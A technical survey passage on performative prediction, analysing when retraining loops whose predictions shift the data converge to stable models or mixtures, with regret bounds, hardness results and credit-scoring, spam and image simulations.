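Perdomo and colleagues showed that exact retraining can fail if any one condition of their theorem is missing. Strong self-fulfilling feedback is the simplest case. With a = 1 and b = 1, no stable forecast exists. When b > 1, one exists, but the forecasts move away from it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that gradient steps of any positive size don't help here.

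Perdomo and colleagues use the loss βyθ, which is convex but not strongly convex, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. After a positive θ the outcome is positive, so the loss is lowest at −1. After −1 the outcome is negative, so the loss is lowest at 1. Exact retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, though the stable model is 0. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the data shift caused by a model change can raise the loss in proportion to the square of the change. The improvement on the old data is sure to outweigh this increase only if it also grows with the square of the change, which strong convexity guarantees.

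Their example for non-smooth losses works similarly. In one numerical version, the loss is 40·max(−1, yθ) + ½(θ − 1)² and the outcome y is 0.1θ. Deploying 2 produces an outcome of 0.2, for which the best θ is −5. Deploying −5 produces −0.5, for which the best θ is 2 again. The loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly, but the kink in the loss lets a small change in the data move the minimiser a long way.

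Gradient retraining settles in both of these examples. In the merely convex one, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ, so θ shrinks to 0 if ηεβ is below 2. In the non-smooth one, the gradient at the deployed model is 5θ − 1, and any step size below 0.4 leads to the stable value, 0.2. Exact retraining fails in both, as it does when b = −2, because it jumps all the way to the best model for data that are about to change.

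Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that gradient steps can diverge on a merely convex loss, using the loss −βzθ with z = 1 + εθ. Each step adds ηβ(1 + εθ) to θ, so θ grows without limit for any positive ε. This proves that the theorem needs strong convexity, but the example is artificial. The loss has no minimum on any fixed data with positive z, so gradient descent would diverge even without feedback. If the operator caps θ at R, the model climbs to R and stays there, and R is stable because it is the best permitted choice for the data it produces. The example therefore leaves open whether gradient retraining works on merely convex losses with bounded parameters.

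### Computing a stable model under strong feedback

Once ρ exceeds 1 by even a small amount, no efficient method is likely to find a stable model for every problem that has one. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is then PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

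The result holds for squared loss, outcomes that respond linearly to the model, and parameters between 0 and 1. How far the ratio must exceed 1 depends on the accuracy the operator wants. Suppose the operator accepts a model if, estimated from the slope, moving to any other permitted model would lower the loss on the accepted model's data by at most 0.001. The problem is then already hard for ratios up to about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ratios much closer to 1 at the same accuracy, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

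Hardt's shortcut can recover a linear response from a modest number of deployments. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because computing the stable model from that response can still be hard. Without limits on the parameters, the stable model is the solution of a set of linear equations. With limits, one must also work out which parameters end up at 0, at 1 or in between, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with d. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that when the response is not linear, any method that learns only by deploying models and seeing the exact retraining result for each may also need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with d.

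Hardness in this sense concerns the worst feedback of a given strength, so a particular loop can still be easy. The self-defeating example with b = −9, for instance, settles easily at ρ = 9. An operator with ρ = 1.5 should therefore find out what kind of feedback the model causes before giving up on retraining.

Another response is to add a penalty large enough to bring ρ below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the stable models worth finding. In the scalar example with a = 3 and b = −2, a ridge penalty of 1.5 raises the curvature to 2.5 and lowers ρ to 0.8, so exact retraining converges, but to 3/4.5 ≈ 0.67. Small gradient steps without a penalty reach the correct forecast of 1.

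### Curvature on average

Unpenalised squared loss is flat in some directions at any single data point, so it fails the usual condition of these theorems, but its average over varied data can curve in every direction. The curvature constant γ of the average loss is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average feature products. For two standardised features (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9, the curvature is 1.9 when both weights rise equally and 0.1 when one rises as much as the other falls, because the two features then nearly cancel. So γ is 0.1, and the maximum allowable feedback is a tenth of what it would be with uncorrelated features. If two features are perfectly correlated, γ is 0 and the operator needs to add a penalty.

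Average curvature is enough because the convergence argument uses curvature only once, in the pull of g*(θ), and g*(θ) is already an average over the stable model's data. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao state three versions of the assumption. Their simplest convergence argument requires only the weakest, curvature of the average loss on the stable model's data. To prove that a unique stable model exists, they assume curvature of the average loss on each possible model's data.

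Lee and Zrnic (2026) note in *Partially Performative Prediction* that their proofs also need the loss to be strongly convex only on average, under every distribution that can arise. In their example, the feature x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is ½(θ − y)² − xθ². The loss has curvature −1 when x = 1, so it is not convex there, and curvature 3 when x = −1. The average curvature is 1, so the average loss is strongly convex.

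The example works because deployment changes y but not the mix of x. If deploying a model raised the share of cases with x = 1 to three quarters, the average curvature would be zero. An operator who relies on average curvature should therefore check it on data from several deployed models, particularly if the model affects who appears in the data. A ridge penalty makes this check unnecessary because its curvature doesn't depend on the data.

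Even with varied features, the average loss in logistic regression is strongly convex only if the parameters stay within bounds, and γ may then be very small. This is because the log loss flattens as predictions become confident. Its curvature with respect to the model's score falls from a maximum of 0.25 at a score of 0, where the predicted probability is one half, to about 0.007 at a score of 5.

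### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank that uses logistic regression to predict which loan applicants will default. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and scaled the ten features to have mean 0 and variance 1. A ridge penalty of 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, made the loss strongly convex.

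The simulated applicants could change three features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty for changing them. An applicant does best by lowering each feature by ε times the weight the bank gives it, so the sensitivity of the data is at most ε. Changing the features did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

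Exact retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. Gradient retraining, with one step of size 2/(β + γ) per deployment, did the same but converged more slowly. In a version with two features, exact retraining at a large ε oscillated without settling.

The guarantees covered almost none of these runs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who used the same simulator, report β = 4.72 and γ = 0.054 on the original data, so ρ is less than 1 only if ε is below about 0.011. At that limit, applicants hardly react, changing a feature by about a hundredth of a standard deviation for each unit of weight the bank gives it. Among the values of ε that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 satisfied the condition for exact retraining, and none satisfied their narrower condition for gradient steps. Gradient retraining still settled at the smaller values.

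The later theorem of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues covers gradient steps at ε = 0.01, but only with a step size more than 2,000 times smaller than the one that worked. Even at ε = 0.001, cutting the error tenfold at the theorem's guaranteed rate could take over 80,000 deployments. For a loss with this little curvature, the theorem correctly predicts that retraining settles but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

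Drusvyatskiy and Xiao ran a similar simulation with stronger feedback, using 200 applicants, a curvature of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 5, which puts ρ at around 200. Exact retraining oscillated wildly. They then damped it with a proximal step, which adds a penalty of ‖θ − θₜ‖²/(2η) for moving away from the deployed model θₜ. With η between 1 and 5, retraining settled, more slowly for smaller η, but with η = 10 it oscillated again.

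They left the reason as an open question, but the scalar example behaves in the same way. There a proximal step multiplies the error by (1 + ηb)/(1 + η), so with b = −2 the loop settles for any η below 2 and oscillates with growing errors above it. The applicants' response is probably self-defeating in a similar way, since they lower exactly the features that the bank penalises. The evidence is limited because only the starting population came from real records, and a formula generated the reactions. Real applicants may react late, unevenly or not at all, and changing their credit use could also affect whether they default.

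## Convex and non-smooth losses under any feedback

When feedback is strong or the loss is merely convex, a retraining loop may have no stable model, or may have one that no known efficient method reliably finds. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They prove that choosing at random among the models a gradient retraining loop has already deployed is nearly stable, and that the stability gap shrinks as the loop deploys more models, however the data change in response. The loss only has to be convex, so the result covers the hinge loss, the absolute error and unpenalised logistic regression.

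### Stable mixtures

A mixture μ is a rule for drawing a model at random. The operator draws θ from μ, deploys it and collects data from 𝒟(θ). The stability gap of the mixture is

gap(μ) = E[ℓ(z;θ)] − min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z;θ′)],

where θ comes from μ and z from 𝒟(θ) in both terms. The first term is the average loss of the models in use, and the second is the loss of the best single replacement on the same data. A mixture is stable if its gap is zero. If the mixture contains only one model, this is the earlier definition of a stable model.

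Randomising helps here for the same reason as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Always showing heads loses to anyone who notices, but flipping the coin breaks even on average. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo use this idea to prove that mixtures with an arbitrarily small gap exist for every distribution map, provided the loss is convex and continuous. Suppose a critic looks for a replacement that beats the operator's mixture. If the critic had to choose first, the operator could deploy the critic's choice and the gap would be zero. Sion's minimax theorem implies that the operator can do essentially as well by moving first when the loss is convex, though this can fail when it is nonconvex.

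In the definition, one draw sets the model for everyone. In Wisconsin's dropout system, where students react to their own scores, the state could draw a model separately for each student and get the same data on average. A travel-time service could not do this, because drivers share the road. If half of them saw one forecast and half saw another, the result would be traffic that neither forecast would produce alone. The service would have to draw one forecast for all drivers, for example once a day.

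### Regret and the proof

Regret measures how much worse the deployed models did than the best fixed model, judged afterwards on the data that actually arrived:

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t;θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t;θ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

A no-regret algorithm keeps Regret_T/T below a bound that tends to zero, whatever losses arrive. Online-learning researchers prove such bounds against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the loss. Performative feedback is milder, so the same bounds apply. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the same property to analyse stochastic gradient descent, where each random gradient also depends on the current model.

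Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns the mixture μ that chooses each of θ₁, …, θ_T with equal probability. On average over the random data,

gap(μ) ≤ Regret_T / T.

The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm, meaning that the same past data always lead to the same next model. It assumes nothing about the distribution map. Regret bounds for gradient steps also require a convex loss and a convex parameter set Θ of finite diameter R.

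To prove the theorem, pick any replacement θ′. Let x_t = ℓ(z_t;θ_t) − ℓ(z_t;θ′) be the deployed model's excess loss on the data the operator collected in round t, and let m_t be its expected value over fresh data from 𝒟(θ_t). The mixture's excess loss over θ′ is the average of the m_t, which splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ m_t = (1/T) Σ (m_t − x_t) + (1/T) Σ x_t.

The sum of m_t − x_t is sampling error. Because the algorithm is deterministic, the earlier data fix θ_t before the operator draws z_t, so each m_t − x_t has mean zero given the past. Such terms are called martingale differences, and their sum also has mean zero, even though they are not independent, since each draw influences later models. The sum of the x_t is at most Regret_T, because θ′ cannot beat the best fixed model on the collected data. Since θ′ was arbitrary, this proves the theorem.

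The theorem does not depend on the distribution map because each comparison evaluates both models on the same data. The replacement is never evaluated on the data it would have produced. This makes the theorem very general, but it also means that a small gap is not evidence that the mixture has low performative risk.

The bound holds on average over the random data, for a replacement that the operator fixes before the run. A replacement picked afterwards can exploit chance features of that run. Farina and Perdomo's bound for single runs adds a sampling term that shrinks only like 1/√T. For a one-parameter model with losses between −1 and 1, a parameter range of length 2 and one data point per deployment, this term is about 0.09 after 10,000 deployments at 95% confidence. Larger batches reduce the sampling error. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether a faster rate is possible for single runs.

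### Guarantees for gradient steps

Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that online gradient descent has low regret on any sequence of convex losses. Let D_t be the distance from θ_t to the replacement θ′, and let G be the largest possible length of a gradient. One step of size η gives

D²_{t+1} ≤ D²_t − 2η∇_t·(θ_t − θ′) + η²G².

Convexity guarantees that ∇_t·(θ_t − θ′) is at least x_t, so

x_t ≤ (D²_t − D²_{t+1})/(2η) + ηG²/2.

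If the deployed model does much worse than θ′ on some batch, the step must move it closer to θ′. This cannot happen indefinitely, because the distance starts at no more than R. Summing over all rounds gives a total excess loss over θ′ of at most R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The argument holds wherever the losses come from and whether or not they are smooth. At a kink, the operator can use any slope between the slopes on its two sides.

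With the decreasing step sizes η_t = R/(G√t), the operator doesn't have to know T in advance, and the regret is at most 1.5GR√T. If the loss is strongly convex, each round's bound gains a term −(γ/2)D²_t. The steps η_t = 1/(γt) then make the distance terms cancel, which leaves a regret of at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2γ). Dividing these regret bounds by T gives the table's bounds on the gap. The numbers are for G = 1, R = 2, γ = 1 and T = 10,000, and the last row also uses d = 10 and α = 1.

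| Loss | Update | Gap at most | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely convex, smooth or not | Gradient steps, η_t = R/(G√t) | 1.5GR/√T | 0.03 |
| Strongly convex, smooth or not | Gradient steps, η_t = 1/(γt) | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | 0.0005 |
| Strongly convex, smooth or not | Pooled retraining | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | 0.0005 |
| Squared loss, log loss | Online Newton step | 5(1/α + GR)·d·ln T/T | 0.14 |

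With G = 1 and R = 2, the losses of two permitted models can differ by at most 2 on any data point, so a gap of 0.03 is small. An operator who can deploy only 36 times gets a much weaker guarantee, with the gap bounded by 0.5 for losses that are convex but not strongly convex and by 0.06 for strongly convex ones. Farina and Perdomo's later algorithm needs far fewer deployments to reach high accuracy.

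The 1/√T rate for merely convex losses is the usual rate for learning from noisy data. Hazan's textbook proves that every online algorithm has a worst-case regret at least of order GR√T, even when the data come from one fixed distribution. In this sense, feedback of any strength does not worsen the rate.

For pooled retraining, Farina and Perdomo's theorem also works with only one example per deployment. The finite-sample guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues requires weak feedback and a number of examples per deployment that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

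The online Newton step is meant for losses that are flat in some directions at a single data point. Squared loss and log loss are exp-concave, meaning that their curvature along their own gradient is at least α times the gradient's squared length. The gradient has no component in directions where the loss is flat. The algorithm keeps a d × d matrix that summarizes all past gradients and takes shorter steps in directions where those gradients have been large. Its regret over T rounds grows only like d ln T.

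Farina and Perdomo present this as a fast rate for both losses, but its constants are large enough that plain gradient descent has the better guarantee for most operators. They state the bound with a factor of 2, while Hazan's textbook proves it with the factor of 5 used in the table. Under the table's assumptions, the bound with the factor of 5 beats plain gradient descent's only after about 420,000 deployments, and with the factor of 2 it would do so after about 46,000. Logistic regression is worse, because α shrinks exponentially with the largest score. If scores can reach 5, then 1/α is about 148. With G = 1, R = 10 and ten parameters, the bound after 10,000 deployments is about 7, which is more than the largest possible log loss of about 5, while the bound for plain gradient descent is 0.15.

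### A cutoff at one half

The theorem still applies in the earlier cutoff example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the forecast exceeds ½ and no stable model exists. With the loss (z − θ)², the alternating forecasts of exact retraining are each off by 1, so the average loss is 1. A constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same outcomes, so the gap stays at ¾ however long the loop runs. Exact retraining is not a no-regret algorithm, because it uses only the latest data.

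Pooled retraining sets each forecast to the average of all outcomes so far. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, 0.6, ½ and so on. From the third deployment, odd-numbered forecasts equal ½ and even-numbered ones equal ½ + 1/(2(t − 1)), so the 10,000th is 0.50005. The mixture's gap is then about 0.0004. Farina and Perdomo's formula for these forecasts differs slightly, but their conclusion holds. Gradient steps of size 1/(γt) produce the same forecasts, because with this loss each step updates a running average.

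The outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0 because the forecasts keep landing on ½ and just above it. This alternation makes the mixture stable. The outcome is 1 half the time across the mixture's data, so the best single forecast is ½, and the mixture's forecasts are all at or very near ½. Farina and Perdomo add that ½ has the lowest performative risk in this example, so the mixture is also nearly optimal here. If an operator noticed the convergence and fixed the forecast at ½, the outcome would be 1 every time and the gap would return to ¼.

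### A response that always opposes the model

Pooled retraining loses its guarantee when the loss has no curvature, and gradient retraining keeps it. Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments contains an example that separates the two. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z is 1 if θ is zero or positive and −1 if θ is negative, and the loss is 1 + zθ. On the data from any deployed model, the best replacement is therefore the extreme value with the opposite sign. The gap of a mixture works out as

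gap(μ) = E|θ| + |E sign(θ)|,

where sign(0) counts as 1. A small gap requires models that are close to 0 and fall about equally often on either side of it. A fair choice between −a and a has a gap of exactly a. No mixture reaches zero, so in this example stability is something the operator can approach but never attain.

Suppose the operator's records already contain one data point with z = 0.5. Pooled retraining minimises the total loss on the records, so it deploys θ = −1. This adds an outcome of −1 to the records, so the outcomes now sum to −0.5 and the best model is θ = 1. Deploying 1 brings the sum back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. Every deployed model has a loss of 2, while a constant θ = 0 would have had an average loss of 1, so the average gap stays at 1. Hazan's textbook uses the same sequence of losses to show that pooled retraining can have regret that grows in proportion to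 T. The bound for pooled retraining doesn't apply because the loss is linear.

Gradient retraining moves θ by η_t in the direction opposite to θ's sign. With G = 1 and R = 2, the step size is 2/√t, and starting from 0 the models are −1, 0.41, −0.74, 0.26 and so on. The swings shrink with the step size. By the 10,000th deployment, θ stays within about 0.02 of zero, and the gap of the whole mixture is also about 0.02, within the guaranteed 0.03. Pooled retraining crosses the whole range whenever the balance of the records tips slightly, whereas a gradient step can move the model only by η_t times the gradient.

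### The average and the last model

In this example, any single model θ has a gap of 1 + |θ|. If an operator stops the loop after 10,000 deployments and keeps the latest model, that model's gap is at least 1, about fifty times that of the mixture. Averaging the parameters also leaves a gap of at least 1, since the average is itself a single model.

Averaging would have worked on a fixed dataset. If the loss is convex, an averaged model's loss is never higher than the average of the models' losses, and Hazan's textbook uses this to obtain the usual guarantee for stochastic gradient descent, which is the same 1.5GR/√T. Under feedback, the averaged model produces new data, and none of the earlier comparisons need hold on that data.

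This distinction reconciles the theorem with the older counterexamples. The gradient steps in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' example diverge only if the parameter set is unbounded. Anagnostides and colleagues' hardness result is about finding a single stable model, which is harder than finding a stable mixture. Exact retraining fails in several of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, but it has no regret guarantee, so these failures don't contradict the theorem. In their merely convex example, exact retraining jumps forever between −1 and 1, the limits of the parameter range, yet the gap of the resulting mixture is only βε, or 0.01 if β = 1 and ε = 0.01.

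The same split between averages and latest choices appears in zero-sum games. If both players use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium, but their current strategies may not. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that, for a large family of such algorithms in games whose equilibrium gives every strategy some weight, play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often and so never converges. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) provides evidence that such oscillation may follow from optimal regret itself, at least when players see only each other's realised moves. These results don't transfer directly to a retraining loop, where only the operator learns and the data follow a fixed rule, but they suggest that low regret alone is a poor reason to expect the latest model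 to settle.

A mixture can be exactly stable even if it usually deploys a model that is far from stable. Farina and Perdomo give an example with weak feedback, where the outcome is two thirds of the forecast and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The only stable forecast is 0. Suppose a mixture forecasts 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. When it forecasts 1, the outcome is ⅔, so its average loss is 1/24. The best single forecast on its data is ½, which has the same average loss because no single number fits outcomes of both 0 and ⅔. The gap between the two losses is zero, so the mixture is exactly stable, even though exact retraining would immediately lower the forecast of 1.

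Farina and Perdomo exclude such cases with a stricter condition, *EVI-stability*, named after the expected variational inequality. It replaces the difference in loss, ℓ(z;θ) − ℓ(z;θ′), with the gradient term ∇ℓ(z;θ)·(θ − θ′), which is at least as large for a convex loss. The mixture in the last example has an EVI gap of ¼. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is strongly convex and smooth in the data, and ρ is at most 1, the average of an EVI-stable mixture's models is a stable model, with a gap no larger than the mixture's EVI gap.

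This result lets gradient retraining end with a single model. With steps of R/(G√t), Zinkevich's argument bounds the sum of these gradient terms. If the batches are large enough to make the average gradients exact, the mixture is EVI-stable to within 1.5GR/√T, and so is the averaged model when ρ ≤ 1. The guarantee still holds at ρ = 1, where the contraction argument for weak feedback gives no guarantee. Steps of 1/(γt) don't come with the same bound on the EVI gap.

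### Does the theorem explain why loops do not run away?

Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem helps explain why common algorithms such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops. By "runaway" they mean a loop in which the operator keeps updating because each model poorly fits the data it produced. In everyday use, the word more often describes predictions and outcomes that push each other higher. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* counts such loops as self-fulfilling.

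The theorem does not rule out the everyday kind, as a change to the video example shows. Suppose quality alone still produces 20 seconds of watch time, but each predicted second now adds 1.2 seconds instead of 0.6, and the platform caps forecasts at 600 seconds. The operator starts from a forecast of 50 seconds and takes gradient steps of size 1/t on the loss ½(z − θ)². Viewers watch for 80 seconds, so the next forecast is 80. They then watch for 116 seconds, and the following forecast is 98. The forecast reaches the cap after about 1,450 deployments. It is too low every time, by 30 seconds at first and by 140 at the end.

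The stability gap barely reflects this climb. When the forecast reaches the cap, the average loss of the mixture is about 7,000, and the best single forecast would have lowered it by only about 16, or 0.2%, because watch times have risen so far that even that forecast would have fitted them almost as badly. The EVI gap does reveal the problem, since it is about 11,700, which is larger than the average loss.

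Larger steps make both gaps small but don't prevent the escalation. With steps of R/(G√t), the fifth forecast is already at the platform's cap of 600 seconds. Viewers then watch for 740 seconds, but the best forecast the cap allows is still 600, so the model stays there. This stable model soon makes up almost all of the mixture. The loop has settled in Farina and Perdomo's sense, but it stopped at 600 seconds only because of the cap.

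*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a milder case of settling in the wrong place. A recommender's positive decisions raise the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and its negative decisions lower it by the same amount. The recommender starts out unbiased, but as it retrains, its predictions drift away from users' true interests. After about 10,000 steps, the errors stabilise at roughly 0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other. The bias doesn't show up in the recommender's records because the retrained model predicts what users do under its influence. For example, a user might keep getting a kind of recommendation because of past clicks, without being interested in it. The 20% effect is an assumption, so the size of the simulated bias is not a forecast for real platforms.

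Common practice also differs from the algorithms in the theorem. Operators normally deploy the latest model rather than a random earlier one. The theorem still implies that, over the rounds so far, no single model would have fitted the collected data much better than the sequence they deployed. Many retraining pipelines use a constant step size, so the bound on the gap levels off at ηG²/2 instead of shrinking to zero. Others refit on the latest data alone, which is close to exact retraining and can leave a large gap forever. Farina and Perdomo's paper is entirely theoretical and gives no evidence on how often real loops run away or which algorithms prevent it.

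The claim therefore holds in a narrow sense. With suitable step sizes, bounded parameters and a convex loss, the average loss of gradient retraining on the data it collects cannot stay above that of any one fixed model by a fixed margin. Whether outcomes escalate depends on how people respond to the model and on the limits the operator sets, as the cap on watch time shows.

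## Nonconvex losses, including weakly convex ones

With a convex loss and bounded parameters, a model whose gradient is close to zero is nearly as good as any other model on the same data. This need not hold for a nonconvex loss, so gradient retraining can stop at a model that is much worse than a distant alternative. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, and so do models that predict probabilities under squared error. The guarantees for these models are weaker, and most leave an error that further retraining does not remove.

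### A loss for which no mixture is stable

In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a one-parameter example in which even randomising between models fails. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, the outcome z always equals the deployed θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². The loss is highest when the model matches the outcome, and every deployed model matches its own outcome exactly. Each one therefore has a loss of 1, while a replacement θ′ has an average loss of 1 − E(θ′ − θ)² on the mixture's data. This gives

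gap(μ) = max over θ′ of E(θ′ − θ)².

The maximum is at least the average of the values at θ′ = 0 and θ′ = 1, which is ½E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]. Since θ² + (1 − θ)² is never below ½, every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. Always deploying θ = ½ gives a gap of exactly ¼.

Gradient retraining doesn't move in this example, because the gradient, 2(z − θ), is zero on any model's own data. A loop that starts at 0.3 keeps a gap of 0.49, since θ′ = 1 would have a loss of only 0.51 on the same data. Exact retraining jumps from 0.3 to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1.

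The theorem that bounds a mixture's gap by average regret still holds, since it does not require convexity. But no deterministic algorithm can have vanishing regret on this loss, because its models would then form a mixture with a gap below ¼. Part of Zinkevich's argument for gradient steps also holds without convexity, so with bounded gradients the mixture's EVI gap still shrinks like 1/√T. But a small EVI gap no longer implies a small stability gap, and in this example every mixture has an EVI gap of zero.

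### Stationary stable models

Li and Wai therefore use a weaker target. A model is *stationary stable* if its average gradient on its own data, g(θ), is zero. They measure how close a model is to this by the squared length ‖g(θ)‖². For a strongly convex loss, a stationary stable model is also stable. For a nonconvex loss, it may be a local minimum, a saddle point or a maximum, like every model in the example above.

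If gradient retraining settles at a stationary stable model, we know only that small parameter changes offer no first-order improvement. The squared gradient, like ε, depends on the units of the parameters, so an operator can compare values only within one parametrisation.

### Progress against the shift in the data

Li and Wai proved the first convergence result for stochastic gradient retraining on smooth nonconvex losses. Their proof needs a limit on how much one update can raise the loss by shifting the data. Let λ be the most that any fixed model's average loss can change per unit change in the deployed parameters. An operator can roughly estimate λ by computing one reference model's average loss on the data from two deployments and dividing the difference by the distance between the deployed parameters.

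They give two sets of conditions that make λ finite:

- **Earth mover's distance.** The data have sensitivity ε in this distance, and the loss changes by at most L₀ for each unit change in a data point. Then λ = L₀ε.
- **Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it grows by at most ε for each unit of parameter change, and the loss is never larger than ℓmax in size, then λ = 2ℓmax·ε.

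The total variation condition suits bounded losses and responses in which a few people change a lot. If a deployment makes 1% of customers behave completely differently, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, however much those customers change.

The proof compares two effects of an update. Suppose the gradients are exact, and let L be the rate at which the gradient changes with the parameters. If η is at most 1/L, a step lowers the loss on the current data by at least η‖g‖²/2. The step has length η‖g‖, so deploying the new model raises its loss by at most λη‖g‖. The net improvement is at least

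η‖g‖(‖g‖/2 − λ).

Each step therefore lowers the performative risk as long as the gradient norm exceeds 2λ. The risk cannot fall forever, so the squared gradient norm must eventually fall to about 4λ². Smaller steps don't lower this level, because both effects shrink in proportion to η.

Noisy gradients make the steps longer without making them more useful. With noise of variance σ², steps of size 1/√T and T large enough, Li and Wai's bound is

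average of ‖g(θ_t)‖² ≤ (4Δ + 2Lσ²)/√T + 4λ(σ + λ),

where Δ is the starting performative risk minus the lowest possible loss. (Their full version also allows the noise to grow with the gradient.) The first term vanishes as deployments accumulate and the second does not. With Δ = L = σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the first term is 0.06 after 10,000 deployments and the residual is 0.44. Using batches of 100 examples cuts σ to 0.1 and the residual to 0.08. The bound concerns the average over all deployed models, so it promises nothing about the latest one.

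Some of this residual is unavoidable. Suppose the model forecasts a direction θ, the outcome z always lies a quarter-turn further on, and the loss is 1 − cos(θ − z). The gradient is −1 for every model, so gradient retraining follows the outcome round the circle forever. If the loss is instead 1 − cos(εθ − z) and the outcome is z = εθ + π/2, the data have sensitivity ε, λ equals ε, and the squared gradient stays at λ². The bound of 4λ² for exact gradients is therefore at most four times too large in the worst case. A mixture spread evenly over the circle is still exactly stable, because every fixed direction has an average loss of 1 on the mixture's data, the same as the mixture itself.

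The noise part, 4λσ, is probably too pessimistic for many loops. The proof treats each random step as if it moved the data in the most harmful direction. If the loss responds smoothly to the deployed parameters, harmful and helpful random steps nearly cancel when they are small.

Li and Wai's bound doesn't require ρ to be below 1, but under strong feedback (large ε) the residual is so large that the bound is uninformative. Squared error with unbounded outcomes, for which forecasts can diverge, also fails both sets of conditions.

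Li and Wai's simulations only partly agree with the theory. In the first, they trained a linear classifier on 800 artificial examples, with a bounded sigmoid loss and one example per update. The squared gradient fell rapidly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the simulated people reacted more strongly. In the second, they trained a neural network with about 3,400 parameters to detect spam in a dataset of 4,601 emails, while simulated spammers changed their emails to lower the network's spam score. The network came close to a stationary stable model, but the strength of the reaction made little difference. Li and Wai suspect this is due to how they simulated the reaction. The score is nearly flat around an email that the network classifies with confidence, so the simulated spammer would hardly change it.

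### Lazy deployment and variance reduction

Lazy deployment removes the noise part of the residual and leaves the part caused by sensitivity. With K gradient steps per deployment, and an added limit on the size of the gradients, Li and Wai's residual becomes

8λ(σ√(2/K) + 2λ).

As K grows, this falls to 16λ², which is larger than the 4λ² for greedy deployment with exact gradients. In the linear simulation, longer lazy periods did lower the level at which the squared gradient settled. With the spam network, lazy deployment did better relative to greedy deployment when the simulated spammers reacted more strongly.

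Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT*, reduce the noise by a different method, adapted from ordinary stochastic optimisation. They divide training into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the operator deploys the current model as a snapshot θ̃ and computes its average gradient g(θ̃) over the whole population. Each later update in the epoch uses one new example z from the current model's data and moves against

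∇ℓ(z;θ) − ∇ℓ(z;θ̃) + g(θ̃).

While θ stays close to the snapshot, the first two terms nearly cancel, which removes most of the noise from that example. On a fixed dataset, the result would be correct on average. Under feedback, it is slightly biased because z comes from the data that θ produced and g(θ̃) from the data that θ̃ produced.

Xie and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks like 1/T, instead of 1/√T, down to a residual of order ε² + ε⁴ that doesn't depend on the noise. However, they only assume a limit on how much shifted data can change the loss, and their proof applies that limit to the gradient as well. The result therefore also needs the gradient to change at a bounded rate with the data, which many smooth losses satisfy when features and parameters are bounded.

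The table gives the residuals for L = σ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The SPRINT figure uses the constants in Xie and colleagues' proof.

| Update | Data per deployment | Residual at most |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one example | 1 example | 0.44 |
| Greedy, one batch | 100 examples | 0.08 |
| Lazy, 100 steps | 100 examples | 0.27 |
| Lazy, unlimited steps | Unlimited | 0.16 |
| Greedy, exact gradient | Unlimited | 0.04 |
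| SPRINT | 1 example, and everyone at each snapshot | 0.16 |

These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that one method beats another, but they suggest that an operator with 100 examples per deployment should try averaging them into one step before trying 100 separate steps. SPRINT is also demanding to run, because an epoch of m updates on a population of n people takes n + 2m gradient computations and the operator must observe everyone's response to each snapshot. Xie and colleagues expect SPRINT to outperform greedy retraining when the population is not too large or the noise is high.

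SPRINT converged faster than greedy gradient retraining in three simulations, each run at three strengths of feedback. The credit simulation trained a two-layer network for 40 epochs on 5,000 people, who changed some of their features by 0.01, 0.2 or 0.4 times the gradient of the network's output. SPRINT reached a lower training loss in less time at all three strengths, and its advantage was clearer at the two larger ones. The other two simulations used about 12,000 images of handwritten digits and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

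Results for the squared gradient, which the theorem is about, were less uniform. On the digits, SPRINT's squared gradient was much smaller throughout. On the credit data and CIFAR-10, it was smaller at two of the three strengths. At the third, where SPRINT had started from a worse model, it was similar by the end. Xie and colleagues ran each CIFAR-10 setting only once, so luck in the starting point could account for some of the differences.

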